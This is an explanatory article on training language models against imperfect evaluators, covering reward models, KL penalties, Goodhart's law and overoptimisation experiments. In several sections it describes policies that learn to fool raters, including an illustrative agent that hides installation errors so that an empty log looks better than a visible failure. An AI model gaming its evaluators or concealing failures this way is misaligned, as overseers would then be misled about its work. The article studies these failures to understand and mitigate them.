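# Optimising language models against imperfect evaluators when outputs are hard to grade

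## Preference-based training and the evaluators it relies on

Preference-based training adjusts a language model so that its answers score well with an evaluator, which may be a person or a second model standing in for one. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gained wide attention through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in late 2022. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. It defines a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt, and training shifts that distribution. The people who compare or score its answers are called *raters*.

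Developers can check the answers to some requests mechanically. For example, they can check whether a model gives 408 as the product of 17 and 24, or run a sorting program on test inputs and compare its output with the correctly sorted lists. The tests may miss a fault, but grading the cases they cover doesn't require anyone's opinion. Developers can use the result of such a check directly as the reward, which Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

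A forty-page report has no single right summary. A summary for a minister would leave out the method, while one for a statistician would keep it, and two careful editors writing for the same reader would still cut different paragraphs. Advice is even harder to grade. Whether someone should leave a secure job depends on facts that the prompt may omit, the result is clear only years later, and nobody ever observes what would have followed from the opposite choice. Helpfulness covers both summaries and advice, since it depends on what the asker was trying to do.

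In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task *crisp* if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it, and *fuzzy* if it lacks clear criteria. Fuzziness alone does little harm. People can spot a bus in a photograph, for example, even though nobody can write down exact rules for doing so. The problem lies with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear and human judgement also errs systematically. They focus on AI systems that carry out safety research, and cite nineteenth-century physics as a warning, because experts then widely accepted a light-carrying aether without supporting evidence.

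The term *hard-to-grade task* covers this class, and also tasks that people can judge well but only with a lot of work, such as a legal memorandum that takes a specialist a day to check. Whether a task is hard to grade depends partly on the grader, because some tasks are easy for a domain expert to supervise and hard for everyone else. Bowkis and colleagues count writing as easy to supervise because, although it is fuzzy, human feedback on it is reliable enough to train on. That seems right for tone and readability but more doubtful for content. Lambert's list of faults in RLHF-trained chat models includes hedging, pandering to the user, and long, confident answers that scored well without being more helpful.

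### From a starting model to a trained policy

Training begins with a *base model*, a network that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Given a question, a base model may continue with more questions instead of answering. So developers first fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good responses, and they keep a frozen copy of the result. According to Lambert, this stage used about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard.

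Next, the model generates several answers to one prompt, and raters say which they prefer. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Reinforcement learning produces far more answers than people could read, so developers fit a *reward model* to these comparisons to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer.

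The standard way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It turns two scores into a probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose that A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the probability that the rater chooses A is 1/1.22, or about 82 per cent. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability. Fitting adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log P over the data. This pair adds 0.20 to the loss if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B. In the second case, fitting moves the two scores towards each other.

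The formula treats each choice as a noisy reading of an underlying strength, so random errors average out as comparisons accumulate, but a bias that raters share does not. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, the best-fitting score for the longer answer will be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. A million more comparisons would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not remove it.

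In the last stage the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))

where x is a prompt, y an answer sampled from the policy π, and π₀ the frozen copy of the starting model. The second term is a penalty on the KL divergence, the average over the policy's own answers of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two distributions coincide, and it grows when the policy often gives answers that the starting model would almost never have given. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. If training has made some answer ten times as likely as it was, the log-ratio is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the objective in effect deducts 0.23 from that answer's score. The price is the same whether the new answer is an improvement or an exploit.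 Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still apply the penalty in 2026, while many projects that train reasoning on verifiable rewards have switched it off.

Developers have several ways to use such a reward. *Best-of-n* samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the algorithm of the early RLHF systems, makes tokens more or less likely according to whether the result was better than a separately trained value network predicted, and clips each update to limit sudden changes in the policy. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) drops the value network and compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses neither a value network nor a reward model. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, making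 the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO still depends on the evaluator because the pairs record a person's or an automated evaluator's preferences, and Lambert notes that methods of this type remain prone to the same failures.

### The evaluators in current use

The pipeline above has two evaluators, the raters and the reward model. A third is the *judge*, a language model that developers prompt to compare or score answers. An early and widely copied prompt instructs the judge to compare answers impartially and not to let their order or length influence the verdict, which suggests that its designers were worried about these biases. Later research found that judges are inconsistent and favour their own answers over those of other models.

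Language-model judges are popular because they are cheap. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of a judge's comparison at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while judge data has low noise and high bias. That may hold for chat in general, but the claim of low human bias seems doubtful for hard-to-grade tasks, which include those where human judgement errs in a consistent direction. Such bias, unlike noise, persists when a reward model is fitted to the data.

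Many developers now give the judge a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria written for the particular prompt. One published example, for a prompt requesting five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries, has ten criteria. Five are hard rules, such as naming exactly five distinct artefacts, and five are principles, such as using language that stimulates curiosity. A rubric thus splits a hard-to-grade task into parts, some of which are nearly clear-cut while others are as hard to grade as the original task. A language model usually writes the rubric as well, which adds another possible source of error.

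Current training uses all of these evaluators, but outsiders cannot tell in what proportions, because the developers of the leading models do not publish full recipes. In the mixture Lambert documents, developers use verifiable rewards for mathematics and much of the code. The Chinese company DeepSeek finished training its R1 reasoning model with a stage that combined verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences. NVIDIA has mixed purchased human comparisons with feedback from language models, and Anthropic has a model compare answers using written principles, which it calls constitutional AI. Rubrics spread from late 2024 as developers looked for ways to extend reinforcement learning to prompts without a checkable answer, and Lambert treats them as established for skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality. Companies still often regard human comparisons as a major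 technical advantage, and Lambert says that language-model judges tend to perform worse than reward models on tests of evaluators.

### The chain of substitutes

What the optimiser raises therefore differs somewhat from what developers want. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of reward for an experiment with human raters. The highest is the true objective, such as whether an answer is correct. The second is the approval of a rater, who usually works alone and under time pressure. The lowest is the *proxy reward*, the automatic score that training raises. Developers derive it from rater approval because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.

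Raters' judgements can depart from the true objective. People short of time rely on shortcuts and overlook subtle mistakes, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which they approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Raters may also want something different from the users they represent. The reward model adds more error because it learns from a limited sample of comparisons and can fit even those imperfectly. Where no mechanical check exists, researchers usually establish the "true" answer by asking several experts without a time limit, which is more reliable but can still be wrong. Using a judge with a rubric replaces the rater's approval with the judge's habits and whatever criteria the rubric's writer thought to include, so error can enter at no fewer steps.

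It matters whether a policy exploits a flaw in the reward model alone or one that human raters share. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives those tokens a high score. Any rater would reject that output at a glance, but a wrong answer with a tidy argument may fool raters too. Wen and colleagues regard fooling a reward model as less harmful than fooling a person, because people can still refuse the bad output. They also regard it as easier, because the policy trains directly on the reward model's score and never on a person's reaction, so a trick learned from the reward model has to carry over to people before it works on them. They still expected some tricks to carry over, because if raters fall for rhetoric, a reward model fitted to their choices will favour it, and a policy that learns it will then sway raters too.

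Fresh data also helps in only one of the two cases. Developers often train in rounds, and if they collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers, raters will mark down the strings of rare tokens and the next reward model will score them lower. But answers that fool the raters will be rewarded again.

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that optimising for approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 20 contain an error that a rater would notice and 10 contain an error that a rater would miss. Training removes 18 of the first kind and none of the second. The policy is now much better, with 12 bad answers instead of 30, but the hidden share of its errors has risen from a third to five-sixths. This selection effect can occur without the policy becoming more deceptive. The further claim that training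 also *creates* hidden errors, for instance by turning an obvious mistake into a plausible one, needs its own evidence.

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective. Padding answers because a reward model favours length is reward hacking, even if every added sentence is true. *Evaluator-fooling* is the narrower case in which a wrong or poor answer comes to look good to the evaluator. The term does not imply intent, since the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they scored well. *Overoptimisation* occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising during training while true quality falls. Evaluator-fooling can occur without overoptimisation, because a policy can become better at fooling its evaluator on some prompts while its average quality is still rising.

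Overoptimisation is also easy to mistake for overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse, by the same measure, on new ones, so a developer can detect overfitting by holding some examples back. In overoptimisation, as Lambert explains, the policy really has improved at the proxy, but the proxy is a flawed measure. The policy may score just as well on prompts it has never seen, so testing it on held-out prompts with the same reward model will not reveal the problem. A second reward model, fitted to different comparisons, will catch errors peculiar to the first. But if similar raters supplied both sets of comparisons, both reward models will miss the mistakes those raters share.

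## Mathematical arguments about optimising an imperfect evaluator

A proxy reward can track quality closely across the answers a model usually gives and still be highest for a bad answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which the starting model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives answers 1 and 2 with probability 0.49 each and answer 3 with probability 0.02. Their true acceptability, the probability that the answer meets the developer's standard, is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Each answer also has a spurious score, for some feature that raters happened to reward, of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The reward model puts a weight of 0.6 on acceptability and 0.4 on the spurious score, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and the least acceptable answer has the highest reward.

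On the starting model's own answers, this reward correlates strongly with acceptability (0.88). But the worst answer has the highest reward, by 0.02.

The KL-penalised objective described earlier has an exact solution. Gans writes λ for the penalty coefficient β. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

Training thus multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller λ means harder optimisation. At λ = 0.1, the multipliers are about 493, 122 and 602. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these gives about 241, 60 and 12, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the second row below.

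| λ | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Mean reward | Mean acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.917 | 0.017 | 0.066 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.005 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 |

The mean reward rises all the way down the table. Acceptability peaks near λ = 0.035, drops below its starting value once λ is under about 0.008, and tends to 0.4 as λ goes to zero. Early on, training mostly moves probability from answer 2 to answer 1, because their rewards differ by 0.14. The rewards of answers 3 and 1 differ by only 0.02, which makes little difference until λ is also about 0.02.

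Best-of-n sampling shows the same pattern. With four samples, the mean acceptability of the chosen answer is 0.84. With a hundred samples, answer 3 appears at least once 87 per cent of the time and is chosen whenever it appears, which lowers the mean to 0.47.

Gans picked the numbers to produce the effect, so they are no evidence of how often it occurs. He also proves that if the reward equals acceptability, training of this kind can't lower mean acceptability at any λ, so the decline in his example comes entirely from the spurious part of the reward.

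### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split the law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players, but some of them play badly. In training, the highest-scoring of sixteen answers usually scores that high partly because its rater was lenient or hurried.

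*Extremal* Goodhart arises when optimisation pushes outputs outside the range in which the correlation held. Suppose raters compared answers of 100 to 400 words and correctly judged the longer ones more complete. A reward model trained on these comparisons may extend the trend to lengths outside that range, and the policy then learns to write 3,000-word answers.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Careful writers tend to cite sources, so a reward model may learn to reward citations, but adding citations doesn't make a policy's writing careful.

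*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone with other aims to game the proxy. For instance, a seller might fill web pages with praise for a product, knowing that a judge with web access will then favour answers that recommend it.

Whether the policy can count as the adversary is debatable. An optimiser with no aims of its own can still find a fixed evaluator's mistakes, which is why the process is compared to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to fool another. Gans's example is mainly a case of extremal Goodhart, since the correlation of 0.88 holds only while answer 3 stays rare. *Embedded Agency* treats extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

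### Noise that slows progress without reversing it

The regressional case has a simple formula. Let the score U be the sum of true quality V and an error X. Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_V² and σ_X², and that the error averages zero. If μ is the average quality, then the expected quality of an answer with score u is

E[V | U = u] = μ + (σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)) · (u − μ)

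The fraction lies between zero and one. When the variances are equal it is a half, so an answer that scores two points above average is on average one point better than average, and one that scores four points above is two points better. More noise makes the fraction smaller, but it stays positive, so a higher score always goes with higher expected quality, however strong the selection.

The noise slows progress. When quality and noise both have variance one, picking the best-scoring of 16 answers gives quality 1.25 standard deviations above average, and picking from 1,000 gives 2.29. Selecting on quality itself would give 1.77 and 3.24.

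*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, since the developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score. The discount changes which answer ranks highest only if some scores are noisier than others. If an answer scores 3 points above average and a fraction of 0.2 of that lead is expected to be real, its expected advantage is 0.6 points. An answer that scores 2 points above average with a fraction of 0.5 is the better choice, because its expected advantage is 1.0 points.

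Experimenters have observed true quality falling while the proxy reward rises. Independent, normally distributed errors can't fully explain this, so the errors must either have a different distribution or depend on quality.

### Errors with heavy tails

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal (how quickly very large errors become rare) determines which form applies.

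*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how such errors affect the KL penalty. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if, as x grows, the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike normal distributions, which are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

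One can build such a policy by taking all answers that score above a high threshold t and raising their combined probability to c/t, for some constant c. Because each scores more than t, together they contribute at least c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ and c is 1. With a threshold of 100, their probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the average score rises by about 1.5, and the KL divergence is about 0.08. With a threshold of 10,000, the gain is the same and the KL divergence is under 0.002. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t) instead, a gain of one point would require a KL divergence of about 0.94 at a threshold of 100, and more at higher thresholds.

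If the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, the policy's average quality ends up no higher than the starting model's, however high its score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A developer who watched only the KL divergence would see nothing wrong. The same problem can arise when a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent and the tails meet somewhat stronger conditions, raising the threshold also returns expected quality to the starting average.

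Their measurements suggest that reward models of the time did not have this problem. They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, though its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string they found one per cent of the time would have a KL divergence above 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and both reward models were small.

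A bounded score rules out catastrophic Goodhart. For example, a rubric score that gives the weighted share of criteria met can't exceed one. But bounding the score doesn't prevent the failure in Gans's example, where all three rewards lie between 0.48 and 0.64.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. Since this conflicts with the declines measured in experiments, they suspect that independence fails in practice. They give a counterexample to show that the result can fail without independence. Quality is normally distributed with variance one, and the score is unbiased at every level of quality, but only answers within one standard deviation of the average have noisy scores, with error variance four. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from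 answers in this middle band that have large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality of the selected answers as 0. The calculation gives 1, because answers at the top of the band need the smallest errors to reach a given score, but either way quality stays bounded while the score grows without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes a formalisation that drops the independence assumption.

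### When no improvement in the proxy can do harm

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises the idea of a proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation, by any method. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if some policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another policy but a lower expected true reward. Otherwise, they are *unhackable*.

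Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because although the robot may neglect the kitchen, no increase in the proxy can lower the true total. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic, worth one point to the owner, above a clean bedroom and kitchen, worth two. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value between rooms also depends on how large they are. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

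An unhackable proxy is much harder to get for a language model, which assigns probabilities to answers, than for the robot, which either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every stochastic policy is allowed and the true reward is not constant, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or orders all policies exactly as the true reward does.

Even a proxy that ranks individual answers correctly can fail this test. Suppose three answers have true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy scores them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. A policy that tosses a fair coin between the best and worst answers averages 0.65 in both true quality and proxy reward. Switching to a policy that always gives the middle answer raises proxy reward to 0.7 but lowers true quality to 0.6.

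The impossibility result holds even for only the policies with nearly the best proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, because the proof needs only a set of policies that contains all sufficiently small adjustments to some policy's probabilities. But for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. The set of policies a real network can produce falls between these cases. Possible texts vastly outnumber the network's weights, so the weights can't produce every distribution over texts, and the impossibility result may not strictly apply. For infinite sets between the two cases, Skalse and colleagues give one example that has an unhackable proxy and one where the proxy they try fails.

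They concede that the definition may be too strict. It counts even slight reversals, as well as policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which an optimiser would rarely find. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Nearly every learned reward is hackable in this sense, so developers can't use the label to identify the dangerous ones.

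### Raters who see only part of what happened

Unlike these results, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives the evaluator's errors from missing information. An agent acts in an environment, and the rater sees only an observation of it, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and compares outcomes by their expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats those comparisons as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the agent to maximise how good its work looks to the rater.

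In their scenario, an agent has to install a piece of software. The numbers here are illustrative. The installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 6. A failure with a visible error message is worth −2. The agent can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure leaves an empty log and is worth −3, because nobody knows to fix it. Skipping the installation is worth 0 and also leaves an empty log. When the rater sees an empty log, they think there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure and an 80 per cent chance that the agent skipped the step, so they value the outcome at 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6.

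| Action | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.6 |
| Install with errors visible | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Install with errors hidden | 1.5 | 2.7 |

RLHF will teach the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, which they define as an increase, compared with the truly best policy, in both the apparent value and the average amount by which the rater overestimates the outcome (here from 0 to 1.2). The definition doesn't require intent. The agent no longer gains by hiding failures if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds. Once the agent always hides its failures, an empty log always means a failure, so a rater who understood this would value hiding at its true 1.5. The result therefore depends on raters not knowing the policy well enough to interpret an empty log correctly.

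*Overjustification* is the opposite problem, in which the rater underestimates the learned policy less than the best policy, but the learned policy has lower true value. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole hour with an adviser proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Similarly, an agent can fill a log with unwanted detail because the rater would otherwise suspect it of doing nothing.

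They prove that if the best-looking policy isn't truly best, and the truly best policy isn't best-looking, then the best-looking one must show at least one of these two faults. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus average overestimation minus average underestimation. The best-looking policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best one, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation. The theorem assumes that each state of the environment always produces the same observation. The result also holds for DPO.

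One remedy is to account for the rater's beliefs when learning the reward. In four toy settings with a simulated rater, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected method found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the installation example, a success looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can show whether the rater values the two kinds of success differently.

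### The proxy compression hypothesis

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes the proxy compression hypothesis as a single explanation for such failures. An evaluator compresses many features of an answer into one score, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can score the same. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards whichever high-scoring answers are easiest to produce. Over repeated training, the policy and evaluator adapt to each other in a way that often preserves their shared blind spots.

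This is a hypothesis, and some parts of it have more support than others. Any single-number score loses information. However, compression alone produces ties, and under the exact solution above, two answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio. If fabricated proofs score the same as valid ones and start out fifty times as common, they will still be fifty times as common after training, though both will have gained on lower-scoring answers. The share of valid proofs among these will fall only if the fabricated ones score slightly higher or the optimiser reaches them more easily. Wang and colleagues assume the second, which is plausible for hard problems but needs measuring. The theorems above do not cover the claim about mutual adaptation, because they all hold the evaluator fixed.

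### How much optimisation the results need

Skalse and colleagues' theorem and the heavy-tail construction prove that bad policies exist, but they don't establish whether training finds them. Kwa and colleagues themselves think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence than to settle on a high-reward policy close to the starting model. Their reassuring result for light-tailed errors also concerns a limit, in which the penalty shrinks to zero. Lang and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and a policy that is fully optimal for the reward learned from them.

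Real training stops before reaching these limits, and where it stops can matter more than whether a flaw exists. In Gans's example, mean acceptability falls below its starting value at a KL divergence of about 1.1. If answer 3 were a hundred million times rarer at the start, with nothing else changed, it would not do so until a divergence of about 6.6. A developer who stopped at 3 would leave mean acceptability below its starting value in the first case and above it in the second, though the three rewards are the same in both. To tell the cases apart, the developer would have to know how common and how bad the overrated answers are, which on a hard-to-grade task requires a better measure of quality than the evaluator.

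## Experiments with a known stand-in for the true objective

In these experiments, researchers choose one reward model, the *gold reward model*, and treat its score as the true objective. They train a second, weaker reward model on the gold model's preference labels, then train the policy against this proxy alone. Scoring an answer with the gold model takes little effort, so researchers can track "true" quality throughout a training run. Doing the same with human raters would take a huge number of comparisons.

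Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on human comparisons. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and used the standard deviation of the gold scores as the unit.

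The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of 100, it was an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

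### The two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the average gold score. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd.

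*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for using d rather than the KL divergence itself. If the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy with KL divergence K can raise the average gold score by more than σ√(2K), a limit proportional to d.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Take an answer that outscores a share u of the starting model's answers. It wins if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers, which is log n + (n−1)·E[log u]. For the best of n samples, the average of log u is −1/n, and so, if ties are negligible,

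KL = log n − (n−1)/n

With n = 1,000, this gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). With n = 60,000, it gives about 10.0 nats. The table below shows values for one curve, using the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
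| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain in gold score comes from the first few samples. The later decline is slow, and the score would return to zero only at d = 4, which takes about 24 million samples.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment with 60,000 samples, whose result the formula predicted successfully. The extrapolation was modest, because multiplying n by sixty raises d by only 30 per cent. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. They acknowledge that it can't be right near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. They found both formulas by trying out curves on data, not by deriving them from a theory of how reward models fail.

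Reinforcement learning also moves the policy much further than best-of-n sampling does for the same effect. Lambert estimates in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that it uses about ten times the KL divergence, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimisation. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

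### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a later, gentler decline. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. The peak is at exp(α/β − 1), so a small change in β can move it a long way, and a developer who estimated β slightly wrong would badly misjudge when to stop. For example, if α were 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raise its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

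More comparisons helped as well, but below about 2,000 the reward models learned almost nothing. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons reached 0.686 on average, and four passes over the same 2,000 lowered that only to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reached 0.655.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. These similarities surprised Gao and colleagues, who had expected a larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. They tested only these two sizes, both from the GPT-3 generation, and did not think either could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

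Aouad and colleagues repeated the data experiment with current models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They then recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached for any n. This peak grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this relationship explained 99.2 per cent of the variance, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line in M.

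Under such a law, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes from the first 10,000 or so. The law also fits smoothly from 600 comparisons upwards, which suggests that the threshold near 2,000 was specific to the older models. The law's exact form is less certain, because log M without the square root fitted the smallest proxy slightly better when labels were noisy.

They also argue that a developer should let the KL divergence grow in proportion to log M, because a policy that moves further than its data supports risks overoptimisation. Their law describes the height of the peak, but a developer must also know where to stop optimising to reach it. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates KL-penalised training, but did not train a policy.

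### KL penalties and early stopping

If the gold score peaks and then falls, the obvious defence is to stop at the peak. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They trained with several penalty strengths and plotted gold score against KL divergence, and all the runs followed the same curve. Runs with stronger penalties settled at earlier points on it. At a given KL divergence, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm.

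*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer setup. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the evaluator was a judge trained from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, and the gold standard was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Reward hacking, as measured by the gold standard, was similar across penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

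*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives one explanation. A KL limit narrows the range of policies that training can reach, but training still maximises the same mistaken score within that range.

The penalty's effect also depends on which policy it uses as its reference, which the comparison with early stopping leaves out. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes *reference resets*, which periodically replace the frozen copy of the starting model with the current policy. In theory, this should have the same effect as a weaker penalty. Under the exact solution given earlier, each completed round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so two rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/2. But when a 1-billion-parameter model was trained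 to summarise, resets improved the gold score over a fixed β by more than lowering β on a matching schedule did. The paper attributes this to the resets keeping the policy near the region where the reward model proved reliable in the previous round. Real training doesn't reach the theoretical optimum, so the final policy depends on the path training takes.

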